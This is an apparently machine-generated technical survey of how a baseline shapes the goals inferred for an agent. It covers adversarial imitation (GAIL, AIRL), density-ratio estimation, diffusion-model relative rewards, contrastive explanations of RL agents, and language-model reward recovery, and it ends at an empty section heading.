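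q × log D + p × log(1 − D)

At the maximum, the slope q/D − p/(1 − D) is zero. This gives D = q/(q + p), so the odds D/(1 − D) are q/p, and:

log-odds = log(q / p)

The log-odds are the log-ratio of target to baseline, with the expert as the target and the current learner as the baseline. Several methods use them directly as the learner's reward.

Suppose the expert chooses between actions A and B and picks A 90% of the time. The table shows what an ideal classifier would output for four learners.

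| Learner picks A | Classifier's probability of "expert" for A | Log-odds for A | Log-odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 80% | 0.53 | +0.12 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.49 | −0.05 | +0.69 |

The expert behaves identically in every row. Compared with a learner at 50%, the uniform baseline, the expert appears to want A strongly. As the learner improves, the signal for A falls from 0.59 to 0.12 and then to zero, so the classifier carries the least information about the expert's goal when the imitation is perfect. If the learner overshoots to 95%, the expert appears to prefer B.

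This matters a lot to anyone who hopes to keep the classifier after training as a record of what the expert was trying to do. A researcher who only wants a robot that moves like the expert can ignore it, because they no longer need the classifier once the learner matches the expert.

The classifier's reward is also useful only for small changes to the policy. At 80%, A earns 0.12 and B earns −0.69, so a learner that fully maximized this reward would pick A every time, which the expert doesn't do. Arenz and Neumann make the general point that the reward is specific to the current learner, and that maximizing it usually won't reproduce the expert. Adversarial methods therefore change the policy a little, retrain the classifier, and repeat.

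In a task with many steps, the classifier's log-ratio compares how often the expert and the learner get into a situation, as well as what they do there. Suppose the expert spends 20% of its time near a charging station and the learner spends 2%. This adds log 10, or 2.30, to the log-ratio for every action near the station, including actions that both agents choose equally often once they are there. The expert therefore appears to value being near the station. That may well be right, but the size of the apparent value depends on how much time the learner currently spends there.

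### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Adversarial imitation methods differ in which measure of distance between expert and learner they reduce, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The choice of measure doesn't affect the final policy if the learner can match the expert exactly. But some learners never do, however long they train, and the measure then determines which mistakes remain.

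Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the learner's steering always follows a single bell curve. The learner can spread its curve over both routes, which sometimes means driving into the obstacle, or it can settle on one side. Arenz and Neumann note that researchers often prefer measures that make the learner settle on one side, because they are safer. If the learner settles on the left, the ideal classifier scores the left route at log(0.5/1), or −0.69, and the right route very highly. The expert has no preference, but it appears to prefer the right only because the learner's single bell curve cannot cover both routes without also covering the obstacle.

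### Removing the learner from the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still mean something after training. They object that GAIL's classifier is unsuitable because it ends up at 0.5 for every situation and action. Their method, AIRL, uses the fact that the learner's own action probabilities are known, and builds them into the classifier:

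D = e^f / (e^f + learner's probability)

The log-odds of this classifier are f − log(learner's probability), and only f has to be learned. The ideal log-odds for a single choice are log(expert's probability) − log(learner's probability). The learner's term cancels when the two are set equal, so f must equal log(expert's probability).

In the example, f is log 0.9, or −0.11, for action A and log 0.1, or −2.30, for action B, whichever learner the classifier trained against. Against the 50% learner, the log-odds for action A are 0.59, which is −0.11 minus log 0.5. The gap of 2.20 between the two actions' values of f remains even when the learner copies the expert perfectly and the log-odds are zero.

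AIRL still has a baseline, the uniform one, because Fu and colleagues assume that the expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. So the method replaces a baseline that changes during training with a fixed one.

In tasks with many steps, f still depends partly on the learner. AIRL's formula removes the learner's action probabilities but not how often it visits each situation, so f settles only when the learner goes where the expert goes. Fu and colleagues originally justified the method by arguing that training f is equivalent to finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Arenz and Neumann counter that this holds only after training has finished, and only if the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly.

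Arenz and Neumann give a different and in some ways stronger justification. They prove that, with an ideal classifier, any policy that does better on AIRL's current objective is also closer to the expert, even if it differs greatly from the previous policy. The two-action example shows why large steps are safe. When f is −0.11 for A and −2.30 for the other action, and there is an entropy bonus, the best policy picks A exactly 90% of the time, so the learner can move there from 50% in one step. With the ordinary classifier reward, the learner would overshoot the expert and pick A 100% of the time.

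### Rewards that carry over to a new environment

For an expert with many decisions to make, f is the *advantage*, which still differs from the expert's reward. The advantage is how much better an action is than the overall value of the situation, counting all the reward that follows. It favors each correct turn on the expert's route, so it can mislead an agent once someone moves the walls, as with the robot in the corridor.

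Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f = g(situation) + γ × h(next situation) − h(situation)

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h accounts for the value of getting closer to later rewards. h represents the same freedom that v did in Cao and colleagues' formula. Fu and colleagues show that g equals the expert's true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the situation and the environment involves no chance.

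They also need every situation in the environment to be connected to every other by a chain of links. Two situations are *linked* if a single situation can lead to either of them in one step. A checkerboard doesn't meet this condition if the agent has to move one square up, down or sideways at each step, because black squares lead only to white ones and white squares only to black ones. The agent lands on black every second step whatever it does, so its behavior can't show whether it likes black squares. If the agent can also stand still, a black square can lead to itself or to its white neighbors, which links the two colors and meets the condition.

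In small random environments with 16 situations and 4 actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the situation, and the advantage when g could also depend on the action. When the researchers changed how actions led from one situation to another, an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally, while one trained on the recovered advantage did only slightly better than random.

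A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot. The expert ran forward on four working legs, and the researchers then shrank and disabled the two front ones. An agent trained on AIRL's situation-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8 because the expert's gait no longer worked. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so AIRL's reward was much less effective for training the disabled robot.

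Restricting the reward to situations can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't. A reward that depends only on the situation leaves out anything the expert cares about in the actions themselves, such as saving energy.

### Disputes over the conditions

Later users of AIRL often had trouble transferring its rewards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that linked situations are not enough. Their counterexample has three situations. From the middle one, the agent stays or moves to either side, each with probability 1/3, and it can never leave the outer two. All three are linked, but Zhang and colleagues claim that AIRL can't recover a transferable reward there. They propose this condition instead:

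rank(P − I) = number of situations − 1

P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one situation to another, and I is the identity matrix, which describes an expert that never moves. The condition in effect rules out environments with two or more separate traps, like the two outer situations in the counterexample.

The argument for this condition is weak because Zhang and colleagues derive it by setting the error in the recovered reward to zero, which assumes what they need to prove. Also, neither condition guarantees that the reward can be inferred when chance plays a part. Suppose an agent lands in either of two rooms with probability 1/2 whatever it does. The rooms are linked and the rank condition holds, but the agent will behave the same way whichever room it prefers, so nobody could infer its preference by watching it. This can't happen in an environment without chance,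 because if one situation can lead to two others, the agent's choice must decide between them.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the algorithm that trains the learner. They argue that the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular choice, leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the learner's policy, and therefore on the environment where it trained. They recommend using proximal policy optimization to infer the reward, and SAC only to train a new agent on that reward afterwards.

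A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), goes further in defending AIRL, arguing that the rank condition almost always holds when there are very many situations, so failures to transfer must come from the training algorithm. Its main calculation draws the movement probabilities at random, which lets every situation lead to every other one. This is optimistic, since a robot in a maze can reach only nearby squares, although the paper reports similar results when it takes some known obstacles into account. Showing that the condition is common also doesn't help much if the condition doesn't guarantee a transferable reward.

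### When the baseline is too far away

When the learner still performs very poorly, the problem is the opposite of the one a perfect learner causes, because the log-ratio is large but the classifier may estimate it inaccurately.

A classifier can tell a competent robot from a flailing one almost perfectly without accurately estimating how much more likely the competent one is to make a given movement. Suppose the true ratio for some movement is a million to one, and the classifier estimates a thousand to one. Its average penalty on the expert's examples of that movement is about 0.001. The correct ratio would reduce the penalty to 0.000001, a difference so small that training does little to correct the error. But the inferred reward is too low by 6.9, three times the largest gap between A and B in the table above.

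Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). In their experiments, it appeared when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. Collecting more data was an inefficient remedy because the error fell only linearly as the number of examples grew exponentially.

An expert that picks the better of two options 90% of the time differs from a random agent by 0.368 nats per choice, so 55 choices are enough for a difference of 20 nats. This may help explain why an older method that classified whole trajectories did badly in Fu and colleagues' tests. They report that its classifier overfitted easily. AIRL, which classifies one step at a time, did much better.

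Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to put intermediate distributions between the two that they want to compare. They blend examples from both in gradually changing proportions, train a classifier on each neighboring pair, and add up the results. With two intermediate distributions, m₁ and m₂, the sum is:

log(target / baseline) = log(target / m₁) + log(m₁ / m₂) + log(m₂ / baseline)

Each comparison in the chain is hard enough that the classifier has to estimate the ratio properly. In a test with one extremely narrow bell curve and one broad one, the chain was more accurate with 100 examples than a single classifier was with 100,000. It also gave accurate estimates in an artificial problem with 320 dimensions and a true value of 80 nats. Xu and Rivera's proposal to compare random and optimized policies in stages has the same structure.

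In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), including all three of the method's inventors, object that each classifier is trained on one region and then applied to another. The classifier for m₁ and m₂ is trained only on blended examples, but the sum uses its output on the target's actual behavior. They demonstrate the problem with two well-separated bell curves and three intermediate distributions. All four classifiers were accurate on their own examples, but they were wrong on examples from the two original curves, and so was their sum.

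Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch, but it caused no trouble in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to sort examples from all the distributions at once, and take the difference between its scores for the target and the baseline. The intermediate distributions then have to overlap with both the target and the baseline. Neither paper tests its method on the goals of agents. The most interesting question about an agent is often how much it would value something that neither it nor the baseline has done, but the classifier has no examples of such behavior.

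### Comparing two generators

Diffusion models make it possible to compare a target and a baseline without a classifier. A *diffusion model* produces an image, or a planned path for a robot, by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the model computes the slope of its log-probability, which shows which small changes would make the result more probable. Subtracting the baseline's slope from the target's gives the slope of their log-ratio.

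Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, train a small network whose slope matches this difference between an "expert" model and a "base" model. They call the result a *relative reward* and show that it is unique up to a constant if both models represent their distributions exactly. Real models don't, so the network learns the closest approximation.

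In one experiment, a ball had to roll through four mazes. For each maze, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trips between randomly chosen points, and eight experts, each on trips to a different fixed destination. The relative reward peaked at the expert's true destination in 78% of cases. The choice of base model probably helped, because it had learned to steer around walls without favoring any destination. The steering it shared with the experts would largely cancel out, leaving mainly the preference for a destination. If the baseline had been a ball that moved at random, the relative reward would also have favored smooth movement and clear corridors.

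For simulated walking robots, the base model had learned from poor runs and the expert from good ones. Steering the base model with the relative reward raised its average score over three robots from 27.75 to 32.36, compared with 27.84 for an ordinary classifier. Most of the gain came from one robot, Walker2d. The relative reward also raised the average of a third, better model, which was not part of the comparison, from 71.44 to 78.78. In theory, the difference between a poor walker and an expert is too large a correction for a mediocre one, but the direction of the correction was evidently still useful.

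Nuti and colleagues also compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version designed to avoid inappropriate content, using prompts written to provoke unsafe images. The relative reward was low for violent or hateful images and high for harmless ones, and it separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. Judged by this reward, Safe Stable Diffusion appears to have the single goal of avoiding harm. The reward doesn't reflect most of what the model does, which is draw recognizable pictures that fit the prompt, because the base model does that too.

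Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as the original. Its developers changed only the procedure that generates images, which also pushes each image away from a set of undesirable prompts. The relative reward therefore describes a real difference in behavior, but it doesn't correspond to any goal in the network's weights that the base model lacks.

### One expert, two reference policies

Measuring how much the baseline matters in practice requires keeping the expert fixed and changing only the baseline. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind from September 2026.

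Their method compares the expert with a fixed *reference policy* that the researcher chooses, not with a learner. They fit a diffusion model to the expert's demonstrations and subtract the reference policy's slope from the model's. The result shows how the long-term value of an action changes as the action changes, but leaves an unknown constant for each situation. A second stage estimates these constants, and a third removes the value of later situations to leave the immediate reward. Across six tasks, the recovered reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.66 for AIRL.

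In the baseline experiment, Chen and colleagues inferred rewards from the same demonstrations with two reference policies. One was uniform over all permitted actions. The other was Gaussian, so its actions in each situation followed a bell curve. A neural network set the curve's center and width, and the researchers froze this network beforehand without fitting it to the demonstrations. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return, the total reward earned in an episode.

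| Simulated robot | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 4933 ± 53 | 4722 ± 230 | 5861 ± 74 |
| Hopper | 3414 ± 210 | 3868 ± 80 | 4098 ± 248 |

On Swimmer, the uniform reference led to 90% of the expert's return and the Gaussian one to 66%. On Hopper the order was reversed, with 83% for the uniform reference and 94% for the Gaussian. The difference on Walker2d is smaller than the variation between runs with the Gaussian reference, so it may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the baseline "can alter the recovered reward". However, they compare only the returns, not the rewards themselves, so the experiment shows that the choice of baseline affected performance but not which apparent goals it produced.

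A simplified case suggests how the reference policy could change the inferred reward. Suppose an expert's motor settings follow a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Against a uniform reference, the inferred value peaks at 0.5. Against a Gaussian reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the peak moves to 0.60, because the calculation raises the value of settings far from the reference's usual one. If the reference's standard deviation is only 0.1, the inferred value has no peak, and the expert appears to want the most extreme settings available.

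A reward inferred against one baseline can also fail when someone trains a new agent with another. If the expert picks A 90% of the time and the reference policy picks it 80% of the time, the inferred reward for A is 0.81 higher than for B. An agent trained on this reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy will also pick A 90% of the time, but one trained with a plain entropy bonus will pick it only 69% of the time. In other tests of their method, Chen and colleagues trained new agents with SAC, which uses an entropy bonus. If they did so here too, this mismatch could explain some of the differences in the table.

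Chen and colleagues assume that the researcher specifies the reference policy. They note that, without further assumptions, demonstrations can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. For example, an expert that picks A 90% of the time might have no prior habit either way and a strong preference for A, worth 2.20. The same choices could also come from a habit of picking A 80% of the time and a mild preference for A, worth 0.81.

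## A weaker or differently trained agent as the baseline: ability or preference?

Two trained agents can behave differently because they have different goals or because one is worse at the task. Suppose one self-driving car merges in front of a van and another slows down and merges behind it. The first may give more weight to speed, but the second may have the same preference and never have learned how to merge in front. Someone who uses the second car as the baseline can then mistake the first car's skill for a goal.

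### Filtering out differences of ability

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a difference between two agents *ability-based* if one is generally better at the task, and *preference-based* if both are competent but follow different strategies. Their method tries to discard the ability-based differences before explaining the rest. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. It also needs each agent's *Q-values*, which are the agent's estimates of how much reward will follow from each available action. The agent's highest Q-value in a situation, written V below, is its estimate of how good that situation is.

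Agent A drives while the program checks at every step what agent B would have done. When they choose different actions, the program saves the situation, lets each agent continue alone for up to 10 steps, and records where each ends up. It then returns to the saved situation and lets A carry on. A disagreement counts as preference-based only if it meets three conditions:

- *Both agents are confident.* The largest value of softmax(Q), averaged over the two agents, is above 0.8.
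- *They rate the situation similarly.* |V_A(situation) − V_B(situation)| < 0.1
- *They are similarly satisfied with the result.* |V_A(where A ended) − V_B(where B ended)| < 0.1

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. To compare different agents, Gajcin and colleagues rescale the V estimates to run from 0 to 1. If one agent ends up with a much lower rescaled value than the other, it probably made a mistake. If both are confident and do equally well by their own estimates, they probably have different preferences.

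Each agent's satisfaction comes from its own estimates, so a badly trained agent that overrates a poor position could pass the filter. The filter can also discard real preferences. A driver who values speed will rate a traffic jam lower than a driver who values safety, and if the gap is 0.1 or more, the filter excludes any differences in how they act in the jam.

The confidence score also depends on the scale of the rewards. The softmax must use the raw Q-values, because if they were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score with five actions could never exceed about 0.40. With raw values, an agent reaches 0.8 if its best action is valued only 2.8 points above four equally good alternatives, in a task where success earns 1,000. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the agents look more confident without changing which policy is best.

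### The merging experiment

In Gajcin and colleagues' test, a simulated car starts in the middle of three lanes and has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives at a constant speed. The agent gains 1,000 points for merging successfully and loses 1,000 for crashing and 10 for leaving the road. It also gains or loses smaller amounts for its distance from the right lane, its distance from the other car, changes in its speed and heading, and progress along the road. Gajcin and colleagues varied only the weight on progress.

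Each agent had three baselines: a cautious agent with no weight on progress, a second agent trained on the same reward for just as long, and an agent with the same reward but a tenth of the training. The table gives the number of disagreements over 1,000 episodes, with the number that passed the filter in parentheses.

| Weight on progress | Cautious baseline | Same reward, same training | Same reward, undertrained |
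|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The filter gave the right answer every time. With a weight of 1, the agent still merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, and no disagreements passed the filter. With higher weights, it sped up and merged in front, and some disagreements passed.

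The unfiltered totals are almost useless for inferring goals, because agents with the same reward and the same training still disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most comparisons. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which approximates agents' policies with logical rules, similarly reports that in one game the rules for two teammates differed nearly as much as the rules for opponents, probably because each teammate covered a different landmark.

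Several of the totals are almost exact multiples of 1,000, the number of episodes, which suggests that many episodes were nearly identical. The counts may greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence. Gajcin and colleagues also chose the thresholds by hand and acknowledge that the results depend on them.

To describe what each agent prefers, they test which features of the end positions differ significantly between the agents in the disagreements that passed the filter. In their example, they conclude that the cautious agent prefers smaller values of sideways position, forward position, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. The smaller forward position and lower speed fit an agent that gets no reward for progress. But both agents' rewards treated lane position, heading and steering identically, so those differences are more likely to be side effects of waiting for the other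 car to pass. Even when the filter works, the list mixes an agent's preferences with side effects of its behavior.

### When the baseline is simply worse

Gajcin and colleagues don't report what explanations they would have produced without the filter, but an invented example suggests what would go wrong. Suppose the target is a skilled driver who likes to get ahead, and the baseline could be either a skilled but cautious driver or a learner who often drifts off the road.

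| Maneuver | Target | Cautious driver | Learner | Log-ratio, cautious driver | Log-ratio, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in front | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +1.25 | +0.85 |
| Merge behind | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.30 | −1.02 | −0.07 |
| Leave the road | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

The target appears to want to get in front when compared with the cautious driver, but when compared with the learner it appears to want above all to stay on the road, which is true of nearly anyone who can drive. Its apparent dislike of merging behind also almost disappears in this comparison, because the learner rarely manages to do that either. A weak baseline has much the same problem as a random one, but the problem is easier to overlook because a partly trained agent seems like a reasonable comparison.

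### Showing people the disagreements

Gajcin and colleagues took their method for collecting disagreements from DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that makes short videos to help people compare two agents. In the algorithm, described by Amitai and Amir (2022) in *I Don't Think So*, one agent leads and the other follows. Whenever the follower would have acted differently, it splits off for a few steps. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

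This produces far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them by where they lead:

importance = |V(where the leader ended) − V(where the other agent ended)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' rescaled estimates. Amitai and Amir score the end of each path rather than the moment of disagreement because many disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, two cars may pass a truck on different sides and then end up in the same place. The final video shows the five highest-ranked disagreements, leaving out near-duplicates.

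The DISAGREEMENTS ranking favors differences of ability over differences of preference. Suppose one agent ends up in a fast lane and the other in an empty lane. If both agents rate the fast lane at 0.9 and the empty lane at 0.3, the lanes total 1.8 and 0.6, and the importance is the difference, 1.2. Gajcin and colleagues' filter would reject this case because one agent is much less satisfied than the other. If each agent instead rates its own lane at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, they clearly differ in preference, but both lanes total 1.2, so the importance is zero and DISAGREEMENTS would rank the case last.

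Amitai and Amir's two user studies fit this pattern. Both compared DISAGREEMENTS with HIGHLIGHTS, an older algorithm that summarizes each agent separately by showing moments when its choice of action matters most. In the first study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and picked the better player in each of three pairs. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, while the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who watched DISAGREEMENTS videos were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip where the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

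The second study was about preferences. Amitai and Amir trained highway drivers on different rewards, such as speed or keeping away from other cars, and asked 45 people which of two drivers showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of drivers, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. Its clips showed a driver rewarded for keeping a clear lane ahead driving fast in an empty lane, so that driver seemed to give distance less priority. People's confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary in either study.

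### A baseline made from the user's question

People who ask "why not?" often have their own alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns that alternative into a baseline policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

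The method adds a bonus to the agent's learned Q-values:

Q_baseline = Q_learned + Q_user

Q_user adds enough reward to the actions in the question to outweigh the agent's usual choice. This bonus shrinks with distance from the current situation, in proportion to e^(−(distance/σ)²). It has 37% of its full weight at a distance of σ and almost none at 3σ, so the baseline gradually returns to the agent's own policy.

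The program then simulates both policies and describes the results in terms people understand, such as "next to the monster" or "at the goal". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not the baseline, or all those that occur under only one of the two. The user might learn that going right first would lead into a trap.

This baseline is about as skilled as the target and shares its goals except where the user's question changes them, so it is close to the controlled comparison Lipton recommends. However, the user's question determines which goal becomes visible. The agent appears to be avoiding the monster if the user's route runs past it, or trees if the route runs through the forest.

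Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which ones helped more. People favored explanations that covered a whole strategy and gave plenty of information. This pilot survey measured what people liked and didn't test whether they understood the agent any better.

Language models have since made such questions easier to handle. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to interpret a user's question, write code for the baseline policy, and check and debug it. In the test, the target agent controlled pumps that feed four connected water tanks. A user could ask why the agent didn't use a simple on-off controller, and the system would write one and simulate the result. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of questions to the right kind of explanation. Debugging reduced failed attempts to write a baseline.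 No outside users judged the explanations.

The system can also interpret vaguer requests. If a user asks about more "conservative" behavior, it moves each pump setting only part of the way, for example 30%, toward the value the agent chose. Someone who doesn't know that the system chose 30% may not realize that 60% would have been a different baseline with different consequences.

### Searching for the smallest change

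Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, leave the choice of baseline to an algorithm. Their method, COUNTERPOL, asks what smallest change to a policy would raise or lower its average return to a chosen level. It searches for the policy that minimizes:

|average return − chosen return| + k × KL(original policy, new policy)

The number k determines how strongly the search avoids large changes. In one example, a simulated spacecraft learning to land had an average return of about 50. It started slowly, fell quickly after covering half the distance, and landed near the right-hand flag of the landing zone. A version with a target return of 100 came down at a steadier speed and landed further left, between the flags. A version with a target of 0 started very fast, went into free fall and missed the landing zone. The original seems reckless compared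 with the better version, but its slow start seems careful next to the worse one.

All these versions earn points under the same reward function, so the comparison is about ability. It can show how a good landing differs from a mediocre one, but the original's position near the right-hand flag is not evidence that it prefers that side.

The change COUNTERPOL finds is also only approximately the smallest. The KL penalty can hold the search back, so after every few updates COUNTERPOL starts measuring distance from the current policy instead of the original. This limits how far each stretch of the search can move, but not the total distance. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, lowering one policy's return from 368 to about 250 took an average of 1,340 of these resets. There may well be a much closer policy with the same return. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when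 the chosen return is the highest possible one, their search is equivalent to a standard way of training agents, so the explanation amounts to training the agent further and seeing what changed.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026) avoids the drift by counting changed actions. It starts from one recorded episode and finds the fewest actions that would have to change for the expected reward to reach a chosen level, even under worst-case assumptions about the environment.

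In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the return in COUNTERPOL with any measurable behavior, such as how often a car speeds up when another car is close ahead. The baseline would then be the most similar policy that does this less often. This comparison would be more relevant to someone worried about one bad habit, but Rachum and colleagues have not yet built the method. They warn that several equally small changes to the policy may reduce the behavior, and that which one the search finds may depend on where it starts. The same habit could then have several explanations, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

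### Are contrastive explanations easier to understand?

Researchers often justify contrastive explanations by saying that they are shorter. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) write that such explanations are often less demanding than a full description, because people already know the baseline. They acknowledge that the explanation gets long if the two policies differ a lot, so they limit how far a new policy may depart from the current one to keep the changes easy to describe.

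Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find contrastive explanations easier. Participants saw a maze of 20 by 20 squares and a decision tree describing how an agent moves through it, and predicted the agent's next move from a marked square. A *complete* tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A *contrastive* tree gave an action only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and marked the other branches as the same as Alice. Participants had already memorized Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

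Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten. Each participant answered one question of each type for every combination of sizes. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice, which left 51.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
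| Small | Small | Unclear (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | Unclear (p = 0.68) | Unclear (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < 0.001) | Unclear (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Contrastive trees were never significantly better on any measure, even when they were half the size.

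The main reason to use a baseline is to save space, so the most important test of the claim compares a small contrastive tree with a large complete one. People did about equally well with each. When the two trees are the same size, the comparison with Alice saves no space, so it isn't surprising that people did better without it. Narayanan and colleagues also kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen, and they expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better when the complete one is very large. A complete description of a modern AI system's behavior would be far too large for anyone to read.

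The task may also have favored complete explanations. Predicting what an agent will do doesn't require identifying a difference. In Amitai and Amir's Frogger study, participants had to say which of two agents was better, and a contrastive summary helped them a lot. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, asked people which parts of its reward an agent prioritized. They showed participants videos of the agent's chosen action next to its second-best one, a breakdown of the reward the agent expected from each action, or both. In studies with 90 and 50 participants, the combination worked significantly better than either method alone. So a contrast may help most as a supplement to other information about the agent.

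Participants' difficulty is harder to attribute to not knowing the baseline, because 98% answered correctly when asked about Alice's rule halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind may have taken extra effort. But a test in their appendix, which seems to compare questions where people needed Alice's rule with those where they didn't, found no significant difference (p = 0.60). Real baselines are much more complicated than Alice, though. Few people could say from memory how last year's version of a chatbot would answer a given question, so "the same as before" would explain very little to them.

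### From game-playing agents to language models

Newer research has mostly built on parts of these methods. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarizes agents' policies in text, still used HIGHLIGHTS as the comparison method in a user study. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) compares an agent's chosen action with the others available to it and marks the parts of an image that favor each, so it needs no second agent. Gajcin and colleagues' filter would be hard to apply to a commercial chatbot, because users can't see anything like Q-values.

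The distinction between ability and preference is also applied to language models, under different names. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates a model's *capabilities* (what it can do) from its *propensities* (what it tends to do). It measures propensities for preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows little about. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities predicted differences in task performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the approach to more traits. Each test question has a minimum and maximum acceptable level of a trait, because a model can fail by being too cautious or too bold.

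Gajcin and colleagues let the agents differ in ability and then discard the disagreements that ability might explain. Choosing models of similar capability avoids much of the problem and requires only the models' answers. But models with similar overall scores can still differ in skill at a particular task, so a model that takes more risks than another may just be worse at recognizing them.

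## The model before preference training as the baseline: inferring a language model's reward

For a language model, the closest match in ability is often an earlier version of the same model. Companies usually train a chatbot in three stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches it to imitate examples of good replies, and preference training pushes it toward replies that people or other AI systems rate highly. The model after the second stage, the *SFT model*, already has most of the finished model's knowledge and skills, so comparing the two should mainly show what preference training changed. Under the right conditions, the comparison also recovers the reward function that preference training used.

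### What preferences reveal about a reward

In preference training, labelers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns from many such choices to score replies. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(labeler prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2))

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive this from a simple model in which the labeler perceives each reply's reward plus random noise and picks the reply with the higher total. When the rewards are equal, the labeler has a 50% chance of picking either reply. The chance of picking the reply with the higher reward is 73% when the gap is 1 and 90% when it is 2.2.

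Only the gap between the two rewards appears in the formula. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 5 and 3 to two poems about the sea, and 1 and −1 to two proofs of a theorem. Adding 100 to both poem scores wouldn't change any prediction about which poem a labeler prefers. The data therefore can't show whether the worse poem is better than the better proof, and scores are only comparable between replies to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the rewards become unique once someone fixes the score of one reference action. The log-ratio also leaves one constant undetermined for each prompt, so it loses no information that the preferences contained.

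### From reward to policy and back

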